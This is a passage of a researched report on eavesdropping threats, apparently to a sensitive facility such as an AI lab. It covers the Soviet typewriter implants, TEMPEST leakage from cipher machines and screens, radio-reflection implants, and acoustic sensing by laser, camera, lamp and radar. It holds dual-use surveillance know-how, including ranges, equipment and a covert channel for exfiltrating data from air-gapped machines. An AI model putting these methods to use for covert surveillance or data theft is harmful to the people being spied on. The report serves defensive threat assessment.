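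The implant could not detect the space bar, tab, backspace or shift key, because none of them moved the six arms. It also missed the hyphen. "Room A-23" would have become "rooma23", and compression then made the result more ambiguous. A patient reader could still follow most of the text.

The implant stored eight characters, or 32 bits, and then sent them in a short radio burst. A typist working at 60 words a minute would have filled this memory about every two seconds. A page of 2,000 characters would have been 8,000 bits, which a digital telephone line carries in an eighth of a second. Text takes so few bits that the transmitter could stay silent almost all the time.

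Three of the five versions ran on batteries. The other two drew mains power through the typewriter and signalled to the listeners whether the typewriter was switched on. On some machines, a special screw connected the implant to the typewriter's moving metal parts, which served as its antenna. Some later battery models had a test point under a screw, where someone with a probe could check the charge. The Soviets may have used the test point before delivery, since Maneki reports no sign that any American took part in the operation.

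### Why the earlier searches missed it

Much of the American inspection equipment dated from the 1950s. Searchers used spectrum analysers, which show radio signals by frequency, but the implants' radio bursts ended before the older models could register them. The implants transmitted only while someone was typing, and the Soviets could switch them off by remote control when inspectors were around. The Soviets also chose frequencies close to those of local television stations, whose strong signals masked the weak bursts. Maneki thinks newer analysers, which could add up energy over time, might have caught the implants. But the searchers would still have needed luck, since the typewriter and the implant both had to be on and the analyser had to cover the right frequencies.

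Another standard tool, the *non-linear detector*, can find electronics that are switched off. It sends out a radio signal and checks for harmonics, echoes at multiples of the original frequency, which electronic components tend to produce. The implant's designers had built in filters to suppress these harmonics, which Maneki takes as evidence that the Soviets knew how American teams searched. Visual inspection was also unlikely to reveal the implant, because the bar looked like solid metal. According to Crypto Museum, even a trained IBM engineer could not have told it from the original.

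In 1978 inspectors found an antenna in an embassy chimney, but nobody in US intelligence could work out what it was for. CBS News, which broke the typewriter story in March 1985, reported that experts had since connected an antenna found after a fire in 1978 with an earlier version of the operation. Crypto Museum says the chimney antenna was sized for two of the three frequency bands the implants used, and suggests that it relayed signals from the weaker battery models. CBS also described antennas hidden in the embassy walls, but the museum thinks this highly unlikely because inspectors had searched the building thoroughly.

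A technician examined the typewriters that same year. He assumed that a bug would draw power from the machine, so he X-rayed only the switch, the motor and its starting capacitor. Maneki says he found nothing because the implants then ran on batteries, but by her own dates the first mains-powered implant was on its way to Moscow in November 1977. She does not say whether the technician failed to check that machine or missed the signs in it. The State Department did nothing to protect its typewriters, despite what Maneki calls "other indicators" that the Soviets were exploiting them.

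### Getting at the machines

Maneki writes that Soviet intelligence most likely installed the implants while Soviet customs held the typewriters, so the attackers probably never needed to enter the embassy. Engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install an implant in half an hour, and Crypto Museum estimates less than an hour including unpacking and repacking. The State Department sent cipher equipment through guarded channels, but typewriters travelled with ordinary office furniture, without packaging that would show whether anyone had opened it.

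The attackers would still have had to choose which typewriters to bug. Crypto Museum suggests that they looked for ones with TEMPEST modifications, which limit leaking signals. An embassy would pay for these modifications only where it expected secret work, so they may have shown the attackers which machines to bug. If the embassy had about 250 typewriters, roughly one in seven of those the NSA took back contained an implant, compared with one in 30 of the rest. The NSA had taken its machines from the most sensitive offices, so the pattern fits the museum's suggestion, though 13 implants are too few to prove it.

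### What the history admits and what it leaves out

Nobody knows how much the Soviet Union learned. The FBI tried to find out when each bugged typewriter arrived, which office it was in and who used it, but failed because the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years and staff rotated about as often. Maneki calls the operation a "lucrative source of information" for the Soviets. That is plausible for machines in sensitive offices over about eight years, but the surviving records don't show which documents staff typed on them.

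The history was written for the NSA, which discovered the implants, and is generous to the agency and hard on the State Department. The technical account is more reliable because NSA engineers took the devices apart.

Some of the story is still secret. The classified version from 2007, NSA's *Learning from the Enemy*, came out in January 2011 without the ally's identity, the description of the ally's bug, part of the reason for keeping the plan from the CIA, many staff names and several methods of detecting tampering. A passage after the damage assessment also seems to be missing. The 2018 public edition describes some of the tamper protection, including the marked staples and light sensors, but still doesn't name the ally. The description of the implant is public, apart from details such as the grouping of characters.

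### Control from purchase to disposal

All 16 implants were in typewriters, so the Soviets could read a document before a clerk encrypted it for transmission. A searcher who examines only encryption equipment will miss this kind of attack. An NSA technician told Maneki that his colleagues had learned from the find to pay more attention to machines that handle unencrypted text.

The Soviet services had already applied that lesson to themselves by barring their staff from typing classified material on electric typewriters. They sent manual typewriters for this work from Moscow to their embassies only in diplomatic pouches, and embassy staff had to keep the machines in sealed containers when not using them.

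In 1988 the State Department built a facility to inspect and package all equipment that would handle unencrypted text at its posts abroad. These checks protect a machine only until it is delivered. After that, someone has to record where the machine is, who has repaired it and whether it still matches its original X-ray, and keep those records for as long as the machine is in use, preferably longer. The FBI's failure shows what can happen when such records are thrown away. Inspecting a machine when it is retired, before it is scrapped, can also reveal an implant that every earlier search missed.

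Tamper protection also depends on the people who use it. In the spring of 1984 an NSA chemist visited a US Navy ship and asked the man in charge of its cipher keys where he stored them. He showed her the plastic bags that had held the tamper-proof canister and told her they were excellent for storing fish bait. He had also taken all the keys out of the canister at once, when he should have removed only that day's key.

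## How do machines leak what they process?

Soviet technicians had to open each of the embassy's typewriters and build a bug into it to read what was typed. Many machines leak what they process without such tampering, because the currents inside them send out radio waves and disturb nearby wiring, and their moving parts make sounds. A researcher at a Bell Telephone laboratory discovered this by accident in 1943 while testing a cipher device that the US Army and Navy used for teleprinter messages.

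### A cipher machine that broadcast its messages

The device, the 131-B2 mixer, combined each character of a message with a character from a tape of random key and sent the result. If the key is truly random and nobody uses it twice, an eavesdropper who records the result learns nothing about the message. But according to NSA's *TEMPEST*, a 1972 article in one of the agency's secret journals, an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the mixer stepped. When the researcher studied the spikes, he found he could read the message itself.

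Crypto Museum's *TEMPEST* explains how equipment that processed teleprinter text leaked it. A teleprinter represents each character as five on-or-off signals, and the equipment handled these with five relays, which are switches worked by electromagnets. The relays did not all move at the same instant, so each produced its own pulse, and the pattern of pulses identified the character.

Bell had sold the mixer to the military as secure, so it reported the problem to the Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch. The officers doubted that anyone could exploit such tiny pulses in the field and asked for proof. Bell's engineers moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, across the road and about 80 feet from a Signal Corps cipher centre. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75 per cent of the text.

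Bell then built a modified mixer with shielding and filters, but the engineers had to enclose almost the whole machine. It overheated, was hard to repair and left operators little access to the controls. The Signal Corps rejected it and advised commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around each communications centre. That zone was too small, since it extended only about 50 feet in each direction and Bell's engineers had read the traffic from 80 feet away.

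After the war most of the people involved went back to civilian life, and the Army dispersed or destroyed the files. In 1951 the CIA found the leak again while experimenting with the same model, and read plain text about a quarter of a mile down the signal line. Filters largely stopped the leak along the wires, but the mixers still radiated through the air. A new rule required US signals intelligence stations to control the area within 200 feet, to run at least ten teleprinters at once so that their signals would mask one another, or to get a waiver. According to the NSA article, the 200-foot figure was arbitrary, and was the largest zone that most stations could reasonably maintain.

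Engineers then tested every other cipher machine and found that all of them radiated. Rotor machines, which encrypt with turning wheels, made the voltage on their power lines fluctuate with the number of wheels in motion. The remedies often fell short. One modification made all of a teleprinter's relays operate together, so that each character produced one spike instead of five. The size of the spike still varied with the character, so analysts could read it quickly.

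### Signs that others knew

In 1962 an officer at a small American intelligence post in Japan was making a required inspection of the 200 feet around his cipher centre. A hospital controlled by the Japanese government stood about 100 feet away. He noticed a carefully concealed antenna under the eaves of its carport, with wires leading through the wall. The antenna was gone by the next day. The many television antennas on the hospital roof pointed towards Tokyo, except for one that pointed at the cipher centre.

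Two years later searchers found more than 40 microphones in the US embassy in Moscow. They also found a large metal grid buried in the ceiling above the State Department's communications area, with a wire leading away from it. The NSA article connects these finds with limits on radio interference that the Soviet Union published in 1954. The limits were much stricter for teleprinters than for industrial motors, although teleprinters made less radio noise. A government that cared only about clear radio reception would have had no reason to set them that way. None of this proves that anyone read American traffic, and the article does not say who put up the antenna in Japan.

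Some of the microphones may also have picked up cipher machines. The NSA found that ordinary microphones, probably planted to pick up conversation, could record a machine's sounds well enough for an analyst to exploit them. This was much harder from outside the room, and even a sheet of paper between a keyboard and the microphone usually spoiled the recording. Soundproofing the room with ordinary acoustic tile made eavesdropping from inside it easier, because the tile absorbed echoes and the microphone received a cleaner sound from the machine.

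*Soft Tempest* (Kuhn and Anderson, 1998) retells the best-known account of a successful attack, which comes from *Spycatcher*, the memoir of the former MI5 scientist Peter Wright. Around 1960 the British government wanted to know whether President de Gaulle would block Britain's entry to the European Economic Community, but its codebreakers could not break the French diplomatic cipher. Wright and his assistant Tony Sale noticed a faint second signal in the enciphered traffic. They built equipment to recover it and found that it was the plain text, which had leaked through the cipher machine.

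*Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* (Kuhn, 2006) describes the leak as weak high-frequency pulses on cables coming out of the French embassy in London. The story relies on Wright's recollection, but it is technically plausible because the CIA had seen much the same thing on a signal line in 1951.

### Why a wire transmits

An electric current sends out electromagnetic waves only when it changes. Digital machines work by switching currents on and off, so they give off a short pulse at every switch. The shorter the pulse, the wider the range of radio frequencies it covers. A pulse lasting a billionth of a second has most of its energy spread between zero and one billion hertz. An eavesdropper can therefore listen in any part of that range that isn't crowded with broadcasters and mobile phones.

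Cables radiate much of the signal. A wire radiates well when its length is a sizeable fraction of the wavelength, such as a quarter or a half. At 300 MHz the wavelength is one metre, so 25 cm of wire is enough. Power lines, telephone lines and even water pipes near the machine can also pick up the signal and carry it out of the building. The NSA article gives ranges of half a mile or more through the air in some cases, and a mile or more along conductors, but not the machines or receivers involved, so these figures are a poor guide to modern equipment.

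Within about a sixth of a wavelength of the wire, in the *near field*, the fields are strong but fade quickly with distance. Beyond that, in the *far field*, the signal travels as an ordinary radio wave and its strength halves each time the distance doubles. At 300 MHz the boundary is about 16 cm from the wire, so an eavesdropper in the next room is in the far field.

### Why screens are easy targets

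The wave may be weaker than the background noise by the time it reaches the next room. A teleprinter sends each character once, so an eavesdropper has one chance to catch it. A computer resends its whole screen picture to the monitor, often 60 times a second, even when nothing has changed.

A common type of monitor shows 1,920 pixels across and 1,080 down. The computer also leaves short gaps, called blanking intervals, at the end of each line and each frame. Older screens needed these gaps to move their electron beam back to the start. With the gaps included, each frame takes up 2,200 by 1,125 pixel periods, so the pixel rate is

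2,200 × 1,125 × 60 = 148,500,000 a second, or 148.5 MHz.

Each pixel therefore lasts less than seven billionths of a second. The leaked signal is strongest near multiples of the pixel rate. Monitors use a limited set of standard formats, so an eavesdropper has a short list of rates to try.

Repetition lets the eavesdropper recover a picture too faint to see in a single frame. If the screen doesn't change, the eavesdropper can record N frames and add them together pixel by pixel. The picture is the same in every frame, so it grows N times stronger, while random noise partly cancels and grows only √N times. The ratio of picture to noise therefore improves √N times. One second of recording (60 frames) improves it nearly eight times, and one minute (3,600 frames) improves it 60 times. Because field strength in the far field is inversely proportional to distance, a 60-fold gain would in theory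 let the eavesdropper work from 60 times as far away in open space.

Real gains are much smaller because people scroll and type, which changes the picture, and because the frames have to line up almost perfectly. With the format above, a timing error of one part in a million shifts the picture by about two and a half pixels per frame, which would smear the text across nearly 150 pixels within a second. Kuhn puts the required timing accuracy at more than eight decimal digits.

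This sensitivity to timing also lets an eavesdropper pick out one screen among many. Two identical computers run on separate clock crystals, whose frequencies never match exactly. When the eavesdropper matches one computer's timing, the other's picture drifts across the frame and averages into an even blur.

### Reading a screen with a television

Military specialists had known for more than 20 years that screens leak what they display, but most other people thought that exploiting the leak took very sophisticated equipment. *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (van Eck, 1985) showed that an ordinary television could do it. Screens at that time were cathode-ray tubes, which drew the picture line by line with a beam of electrons, as televisions did, and their circuits amplified the video signal to several hundred volts. The leaked signal so closely resembled a television broadcast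 that the receiver lacked only the timing pulses that hold the picture still, which van Eck supplied with about $15 worth of parts.

He got a clear picture at about 50 metres, or about 10 metres if the terminal had a metal case. Every terminal he tested complied with the proposed limits on radio interference, which regulators had designed to protect radio and television reception, not to prevent eavesdropping.

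Van Eck also estimated a range of about one kilometre for terminals in plastic cases. He had tested reception only in the television bands, and the terminals leaked most strongly between them. He also allowed for a better antenna and helpful reflections, which together would add about 13 decibels. Going from 50 metres to one kilometre in open space takes 26 decibels, a signal 20 times stronger, so about half of that would have to come from the stronger leakage outside the television bands. Walls and city radio noise would shorten the range.

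In February 1985 van Eck's team tried the method in London with the BBC, using a small van with an antenna on a ten-metre mast. They picked up screens inside buildings from a long way off. They worked in broad daylight and many people watched, but nobody asked what they were doing. Dutch authorities had already received complaints from people whose televisions were showing information from a nearby travel agency.

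The team also found that a room full of terminals did not hide the signals of any single one, because each terminal radiated most strongly at its own frequencies, even when two were the same model. The American rule of 1951 had relied on ten teleprinters masking one another's signals. Whether or not that worked for teleprinters, it is a weak defence for screens, because they radiate at different frequencies and redraw the same image repeatedly.

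### Flat panels

Flat-panel displays can leak readable text through radio emissions, as tube displays did. Many people had believed that replacing tubes solved the problem, since flat panels have no electron beam and run on low voltages. Kuhn (2004), in *Electromagnetic Eavesdropping Risks of Flat-Panel Displays*, tested a Toshiba laptop at the University of Cambridge. He put the antenna about ten metres away in another office, with two offices and three plasterboard walls in between and more than a hundred other computers running in the building. After averaging 12 frames, recorded in 0.16 seconds, he had easily readable text.

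The signal came from a cable about 30 cm long that carried the picture through the laptop's hinge. The panel itself gave off almost nothing. The antenna received about 100 microvolts at three metres in the same room, and about 12 at ten metres through plasterboard walls. The extra distance accounts for a little more than a threefold drop, and the rest of the loss implies that each wall removed only about a quarter of the signal's strength.

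Kuhn also tested a desktop monitor from three metres away. It was connected by DVI, a digital cable that carries each eight-bit colour value as ten bits so that the current switches less often. Text was still readable, but the signal was noticeably worse. Kuhn got his best result by choosing text and background colours that leaked strongly. Ordinary black on white was much fainter or showed up clearly only at another frequency. Randomly changing the least important bits of each colour hid the text, and averaging could not remove this noise because it repeated along with the picture.

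These results depended on a receiver built for government emission tests. By 2006 Kuhn expected that cheap programmable hardware would soon make similar equipment available to hobbyists.

### Deep-TEMPEST

Cheap receivers are now available in the form of *software-defined radios*, which pass the raw signal to a computer for processing in software. They work poorly for eavesdropping on HDMI, the digital cable that connects many monitors and televisions and generally uses the same encoding as DVI. At 148.5 million pixels a second and ten bits for each colour, each of HDMI's three colour channels carries about 1.5 billion bits a second. The radio in *Deep-TEMPEST* (Fernández, Martínez and colleagues, 2024) took at most 50 million samples a second, so at that pixel rate each sample would blend about 30 bits, which cannot be recovered individually.

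The cable also weakens the leak. Each channel uses a pair of wires carrying opposite voltages, and if the two matched perfectly, their radiation would cancel out. Real pulses differ slightly in timing and shape, so some radiation remains for an eavesdropper to pick up.

The team, at the Universidad de la República in Uruguay, therefore trained a neural network to infer the screen image most likely to have produced the signal, instead of trying to recover the bits. The network learned from pairs of original and intercepted images showing web pages, research papers and other typical screen content. The team captured 1,302 of these from a real monitor and simulated 2,189 more using a mathematical model of the cable and the radio.

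To measure the results, they ran text recognition software on the original and recovered images and counted the characters that differed. All the figures in the table come from real captures.

| Method | Characters wrong |
|---|---|
| Earlier software without a neural network | 92.2% |
| Network trained only on simulated signals | 49.4% |
| Network trained on real captures, using only signal strength | 43.6% |
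| Network trained on real captures, using strength and phase | 35.3% |
| Network trained on simulated signals, then on real captures | 29.8% |

Most earlier systems discarded phase, the position of the wave within its cycle. A network first trained on simulated signals needed only a tenth of the real captures to match one trained on all of them.

The researchers argue that a human reader could fill in most or all of the missing text, because language is full of clues. That is reasonable for an email or a research plan, but a random code has no such clues. If each character had an independent 30 per cent chance of being misread, an eavesdropper would read a 12-character code correctly about once in 70 attempts.

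The paper does not show how far away the method works. The researchers placed the antenna "somewhat close to the cable" and gave no distance, saying they aimed to improve on earlier software, not to prove the attack feasible. When the monitor used a different resolution, the network got half the characters in the example wrong, and with unfamiliar fonts its error rate rose to 48.7 per cent in simulation. A little retraining fixed the font problem. Adding noise too faint for the user to notice made most of the recovered text illegible, and a background that shaded gradually from light to dark made the network fail completely. An attacker might train a new network to cope with these defences, much as the researchers retrained theirs for the fonts.

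According to Tom's Hardware's *AI can snoop on your computer screen*, the researchers said such attacks were probably already happening but that home users had little to worry about. Their paper gives no example of one. It also does not cover HDMI 2.1, which encodes video differently. DisplayPort, another common video link, scrambles its signal, but *Reflecthernet* (Granier, Davy and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that it still gives off patterns related to the picture.

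### Through a wall in 2026

The most recent experiments come from Brazil, where researchers are studying whether someone could read votes off an electronic voting machine from the next room. For *Coordinated Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks for Voter-Ballot Linking* (2026), Hyeda, Cardoso and colleagues placed a television antenna about 45 cm from a monitor, on the other side of a masonry wall. They found the signal in about ten seconds and watched the voting screen as live video. In an actual attack, an accomplice who could see the queue would tell the eavesdropper whose vote it was.

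Other members of the group moved the receiver further away. In *Do Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks Threaten Electronic Polling Stations?* (2026), Brito, Teodoro and colleagues could read the candidate's number from about one metre away through one masonry wall. At greater distances, or through more walls, they got no intelligible picture.

Both teams used ordinary monitors displaying the official voting screen, so their results don't show that the real machines are vulnerable. They only had to make out a candidate's number, which is much easier than reading a page of text. But they used older software without a neural network, and a system like Deep-TEMPEST might have recovered more from the same signal.

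### How different is an office full of screens?

| Experiment | Screen | Distance and obstacles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Eck, 1985 | Tube in a plastic case | About 50 m | Clear picture |
| van Eck, 1985 | Tube in a metal case | About 10 m | Clear picture |
| Kuhn, 2004 | Laptop | About 10 m, three plasterboard walls | Easily readable text |
| Kuhn, 2004 | Monitor on a DVI cable | 3 m | Readable text, quality depending on colours |
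| Fernández and colleagues, 2024 | Monitor on an HDMI cable | Close to the cable | About 30% of characters wrong at best |
| Hyeda and colleagues, 2026 | Ordinary monitor | 45 cm, one masonry wall | Readable vote, live |
| Brito and colleagues, 2026 | Ordinary monitor | About 1 m, one masonry wall | Readable candidate number |

The distances do not form a trend, because the screens, walls and receivers were all different. The cathode-ray tubes of 1985 leaked far more than a modern monitor does, and Kuhn's receiver was much better than a television antenna and a general-purpose radio. The published results come from university and telephone company researchers, who mostly used modest equipment. A state intelligence service might be able to work from farther away, but its methods and test standards are secret.

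Kuhn's laptop test came closest to ordinary office conditions, with walls, distance and many other computers nearby. But the laptop's screen had only 800 by 600 pixels and a pixel rate of 50 MHz, a third of the rate of the monitor in the earlier calculation. To separate neighboring pixels, a receiver needs to cover a band of frequencies roughly as wide as the pixel rate. Newer screens have higher pixel rates, so an eavesdropper has to find a wider quiet band or accept a blurrier picture.

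An eavesdropper can separate the signals from a crowd of screens by differences in their timing. De Meulemeester, Scheers and Vandenbosch (2019), in *A Quantitative Approach to Eavesdrop Video Display Systems*, used a small software-defined radio to study the leakage from several identical monitors standing together, and proposed a method for reconstructing their video. A 2020 paper by the same three engineers, cited by Fernández and colleagues, reported reading a display from 80 metres under conditions described in its title as "realistic". If that result holds for ordinary offices, an eavesdropper could work from a car park or a building across the street.

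Spying on a working office presents other difficulties. The experimenters generally knew which screen they wanted and what format it used, and they kept the same picture on it. A spy outside an AI lab would have to find out which of 50 similar signals came from the target researcher's screen, then wait for the right document to appear and stay unchanged long enough for averaging. Brazil publishes the specifications of its voting machines, which made the search easier for the researchers there. A company that buys the same monitor for every desk also makes an attacker's search easier.

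There is also little public evidence that attackers have benefited from leaking screens. In 2006 Kuhn wrote that there were few published cases of anyone benefiting from compromising emanations of any kind. His two examples, the French cipher machine and the tapping of field telephones in the First World War, did not involve screens. Secrecy could explain some of the lack of evidence, since an eavesdropper who only receives signals leaves nothing behind to find.

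Judging by the public experiments, the most credible risk to a lab is a receiver in an adjoining room or hidden near a desk. A lab that controls its whole building and the space around it has removed most of that risk, at least for screens. Other parts of a computer leak too, including keyboards, network cables and the processors that run AI models, but most of them are harder to exploit because they don't repeat a picture 60 times a second as a screen does.

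### Making a weak signal stronger

An attacker who can run software on the target machine can make it leak data instead of relying on accidental leakage. Kuhn and Anderson wrote a program that made a computer transmit a tune on short wave by displaying certain patterns on a tube monitor. They could hear the tune on a cheap handheld radio throughout their laboratory and in nearby rooms. Malicious software could send stolen data the same way at about 50 bits a second, even from a computer with no network connection. At that speed, a 256-bit encryption key would take about five seconds to send, and an uncompressed transcript of an hour's speech (roughly 54,000 characters of eight bits each) would take about 2.4 hours. The weights of a trillion-parameter model would take about 5,000 years.

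Eavesdroppers can also aim a radio beam at a machine and study the reflection, as the Soviets did with the carved seal in Moscow. Kuhn and Anderson explain that the circuits in an unmodified computer can alter the reflection according to the data they carry. A reader of an early version of their paper said he had extracted data this way from equipment certified under the US TEMPEST programme. The claim is second-hand, but such a weakness might explain why the Soviet Union used to flood Western diplomatic buildings with microwaves. The NSA article has a section headed "Flooding", but the agency removed the section's text before releasing the article.

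A small implant makes the reflection much stronger. Granier and colleagues put two diodes and two resistors in an Ethernet cable, the standard wiring of office networks, and aimed a radio beam at it. The implant needed no power supply and transmitted nothing, but it changed the reflected beam in step with the traffic in one direction. From three metres away in an office, the team recovered nearly all the data on a link running at 100 million bits a second. Tests in a shielded chamber showed that a stronger beam would extend the range considerably. An attacker would have to fit the implant during manufacture or delivery, or on a short visit to the building, and could read only unencrypted traffic.

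## Can people outside hear or see into a room?

Speech makes the walls and windows of a room vibrate, though it gives off no radio signal. An eavesdropper outside can collect the sound that gets through, or measure the tiny movements that speech causes in a window pane, a lamp or a paper bag. If a screen or whiteboard faces a window, the eavesdropper can see it from outside.

### Directional microphones

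A directional microphone picks up sound more strongly from one direction than from others, for instance by sitting at the focus of a curved dish. Its range is limited because sound loses about 6 decibels (dB) each time the distance doubles. A voice that measures 60 dB at one metre, the upper end of normal conversation, drops to about 30 dB at 30 metres in the open, while street noise is often 50 dB or more. A dish half a metre across boosts a 1,000 Hz tone by about 13 dB relative to noise from other directions, which still leaves the voice 7 dB weaker than 50 dB street noise. At 300 Hz the same dish gives a boost of only about 3 dB, because the sound waves are more than twice as long as the dish is wide.

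A closed window typically cuts the sound by another 25 dB or more, so the method suits open windows, balconies and café tables. Outdoors it has some advantage over the methods described below. *SuperEar* (2025) overheard mobile phone calls using materials shaped to concentrate sound, and argues that laser and radar methods struggle outdoors because they need a fixed object to measure and the target keeps moving.

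### How far speech moves a window

Sound is a rapid rise and fall in air pressure, and a surface in its path moves back and forth in time with it. A microphone picks up sound from the movement of its membrane, but anyone who can measure the movement of another surface accurately enough can recover the sound from that instead.

A window pane moves very little. Well above the pane's natural frequency its weight sets the limit, and the movement is roughly

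x = 2p / (m × (2πf)²)

where p is the pressure of the sound, m the mass of a square metre of glass and f the frequency. The pressure counts twice because the sound bounces off the glass. Speech at 60 dB has a pressure of 0.02 pascals, about five million times less than that of the atmosphere, and glass 4 mm thick weighs 10 kg per square metre. At 500 Hz the pane therefore moves by about 0.4 nanometres (billionths of a metre), or the width of a couple of atoms. At 200 Hz the figure is about 2.5 nanometres, and at 2,000 Hz only 0.025. Real panes resonate, so they move more than this at some frequencies and less at others.

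The drop at high frequencies matters because listeners need them to make out words. *We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar!* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) places the most important information for understanding speech between 500 and 4,000 Hz, particularly around 2,000 Hz, where consonants such as k, p, s and t lie. An eavesdropper who measures a window's vibrations may therefore pick up the pitch and rhythm of a voice but miss the words.

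Light objects move further than the glass. At 60 dB and 500 Hz the air moves by about 15 nanometres, and a thin film such as a crisp packet moves roughly with it, nearly 40 times as far as the glass. Every extra 20 dB means ten times the pressure and ten times the movement. Virtual meetings typically reach 75 dB, according to *Lamphone* (Nassi, Pirutin and colleagues, 2022). Compared with sound at 60 dB, sound at 75 dB moves a surface nearly six times as far, and sound at 95 dB moves it 56 times as far.

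### Lasers

A moving pane slightly changes the light it reflects. In the simplest arrangement, the reflected spot shifts as the glass flexes, and a detector records the flicker. A *laser vibrometer* is more precise. It relies on the Doppler effect, which slightly raises the frequency of light reflected from an approaching surface. The pane in the example would shift the frequency of a red laser by about 4 Hz, out of some 470 trillion. The instrument detects this small change by mixing the returning light with a reference beam, so that the two beat against each other like two notes slightly out of tune.

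People were eavesdropping through window vibrations before the laser was invented. Leon Theremin, the engineer usually credited with the bug in the carved seal, built a Soviet system called Buran that could read the vibrations from up to 600 feet away, according to *What is a Laser Microphone?* on the trade blog FindLight. Beyond that distance the beam spread too much.

Walker and Saxena (2022), in *Laser Meager Listener*, tested what a well-funded private eavesdropper could do. They aimed two commercial vibrometers, costing about $28,000 and $47,000, at cups of water and a double-pane window. They chose conditions that favoured the attacker, with a quiet room, a laser hitting its target squarely from three metres, and a single voice half a metre away. They then cleaned up the recordings and asked listeners to write down what they heard, keeping 97 valid responses.

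When a person read sentences aloud at a normal level, listeners got less than 1 per cent of the words right on average, even with the most sensitive cup. Google's speech recognition software got none right. The researchers tested the window only with a loudspeaker aimed at the glass. Listeners understood no words at conversational level. Above 70 dB they got an average of 0.08 per cent right, and the best listener got 3.7 per cent.

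The best result came from a loudspeaker playing above 70 dB on the same table as a Styrofoam cup, so vibrations travelled through the table as well as the air. Listeners averaged 18 per cent, and one got 65 per cent. This setup resembles a meeting with a conference phone on the table.

Listeners could often tell whether the speaker was a man or a woman even when they understood almost nothing. They were right 83 per cent of the time in the loud test on the window. That fits the calculation above, since the pitch of a voice lies in the low frequencies that move a pane most.

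British government specialists take the threat more seriously. FCDO Services' *Listening with lasers* (2024) gives laser listening a range of up to 500 metres and treats any room with a window as vulnerable. Walker and Saxena mention a listening device with the same reported range, which its maker sells only to police and government agencies. Neither range comes with a published test, and FCDO Services has an interest in the matter because it provides protection against such attacks. But its officers may know of secret equipment, and Walker and Saxena deliberately left intelligence agencies out of their study. Their results are good evidence that an ordinary competitor with $50,000 would struggle, but much weaker evidence about what a state could do.

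A laser can also pick up speech from the speaker's face. Laser light on a rough surface forms a grainy pattern called *speckle*, which shifts when the surface tilts. Laser Focus World's *LASER-SPECKLE IMAGING* (2010) describes researchers reconstructing a person's speech from the speckle on his face, 100 metres away. Skin near the mouth vibrates much more than a window, so the result is weak evidence about what a listener could recover with only a window to aim at.

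### Cameras and lamps

A camera can also recover sound, without a laser beam. In *The Visual Microphone*, Davis, Rubinstein and colleagues (2014) filmed ordinary objects and recovered sound from movements much smaller than a pixel. A moving edge slightly changes the brightness of the pixels it crosses, and averaging over many pixels reveals movement too small to see in any one of them. The Signal Processing Society (2014) reports that they used a camera taking thousands of frames a second to recover music from the leaves of a potted plant and speech from a crisp packet.

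They also recovered sound from ordinary video, although ordinary cameras take far too few frames a second to capture speech at one reading per frame. Many of these cameras read their sensor one row at a time, which is called *rolling shutter*. A camera taking 60 frames a second with 1,080 rows reads nearly 65,000 rows a second, each at a slightly different moment, so a single frame records a short stretch of the vibration. Any vibration in the gaps between frames is lost.

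Nassi and colleagues say the sound in the crisp-packet experiment averaged 95 dB, far louder than a meeting. Their own method, Lamphone, works at 75 dB. An eavesdropper points a telescope with a light sensor at a lit bulb. Sound makes the bulb wobble by thousandths of a degree, which slightly changes the light reaching the telescope, and software turns those changes back into speech. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), a survey, describes the earlier version, which used a hanging bulb. The 2022 version used a desk lamp and recovered speech with "fair intelligibility" from 35 metres. Nassi and colleagues assume the victim is within 50 cm of the bulb.

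Nassi and colleagues played tones from speakers a few centimetres from a bulb and measured movements of 17 to 55 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Sound that loud moves the air itself by about a micron at most. The difference may come from resonance in the lamp, vibration through the furniture or noise in the motion sensor. Someone talking across the room would probably move the bulb much less.

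The newest work again combines a camera with a laser. In *Event2Audio* (2025), researchers shone a laser on an object and recorded the light with an *event camera*, whose pixels report only changes in brightness. This produces so little data that they could recover the sound as it played. They repeated the crisp-packet experiment with a recording of "Mary Had a Little Lamb". Sound recovered from a loudspeaker's membrane scored 0.67 on STOI, a common measure of intelligibility that runs from 0 to 1. A high-speed camera, whose footage needed processing afterwards, scored 0.45. A loudspeaker membrane is an easy target because it is designed to vibrate.

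### Radar

Some radio waves pass through plasterboard and through curtains that block light. According to *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey of attacks that use radio sensing, researchers began with Wi-Fi signals and later moved to millimetre-wave radar. The radar sends out a signal, separates the echoes by distance, and tracks the phase of the echo from one object. If the object moves a distance d towards or away from the radar, the phase changes by 360° × 2d/λ, where λ is the wavelength.

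For these radars λ is about 4 mm, some 6,000 times the wavelength of red light, so the same movement produces a phase shift smaller by that factor than it would with a red laser. At conversational loudness, a window pane vibrates too little for the radar to detect, so the researchers look for light, flexible objects inside the room.

Han and colleagues used a metal-coated plastic film, found in many snack bags and emergency blankets, that weighs a third as much as tinfoil and reflects radar well. They played speech through a loudspeaker at 75 dB, half a metre from the film, with the radar 1.5 metres away. A neural network not trained on those voices cleaned up the recovered speech, which then scored 0.80 on STOI. They also claim success through a wall. But their scenario assumes an online meeting with the remote side on a loudspeaker and the film already in the room, so somebody has to plant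 the film or an occupant has to leave a snack bag in the right place.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks What from Afar*, tried to eavesdrop without planted objects or loudspeakers. They used a radar outside a soundproof room to pick up the vibrations that a conversation around a table caused in paper bags, calendars and cardboard boxes. The seats are at different distances from each object, so each speaker produces a different pattern of strong and weak vibrations across the objects. The researchers grouped stretches of speech by these patterns and told the speakers apart with a success rate of 0.99.

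That figure is for identifying who spoke, which is much easier than working out what they said. The useful signal lay mostly between 50 and 1,000 Hz, with noise above that, so most of the consonants were missing. The researchers used several objects and a neural network to restore some of the detail. But a network that fills gaps with likely speech can insert the wrong words, and an eavesdropper has no clean recording to check against.

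### Optical fibre

The fibre that brings internet service into a building can also act as a sensor. An instrument at one end sends laser pulses down the fibre, and tiny imperfections in the glass scatter some of the light back. The time the light takes to return shows where along the fibre it was scattered, and changes in its phase show how much that stretch has lengthened or shortened. Geophysicists use this technique, called *distributed acoustic sensing*, to record earthquakes.

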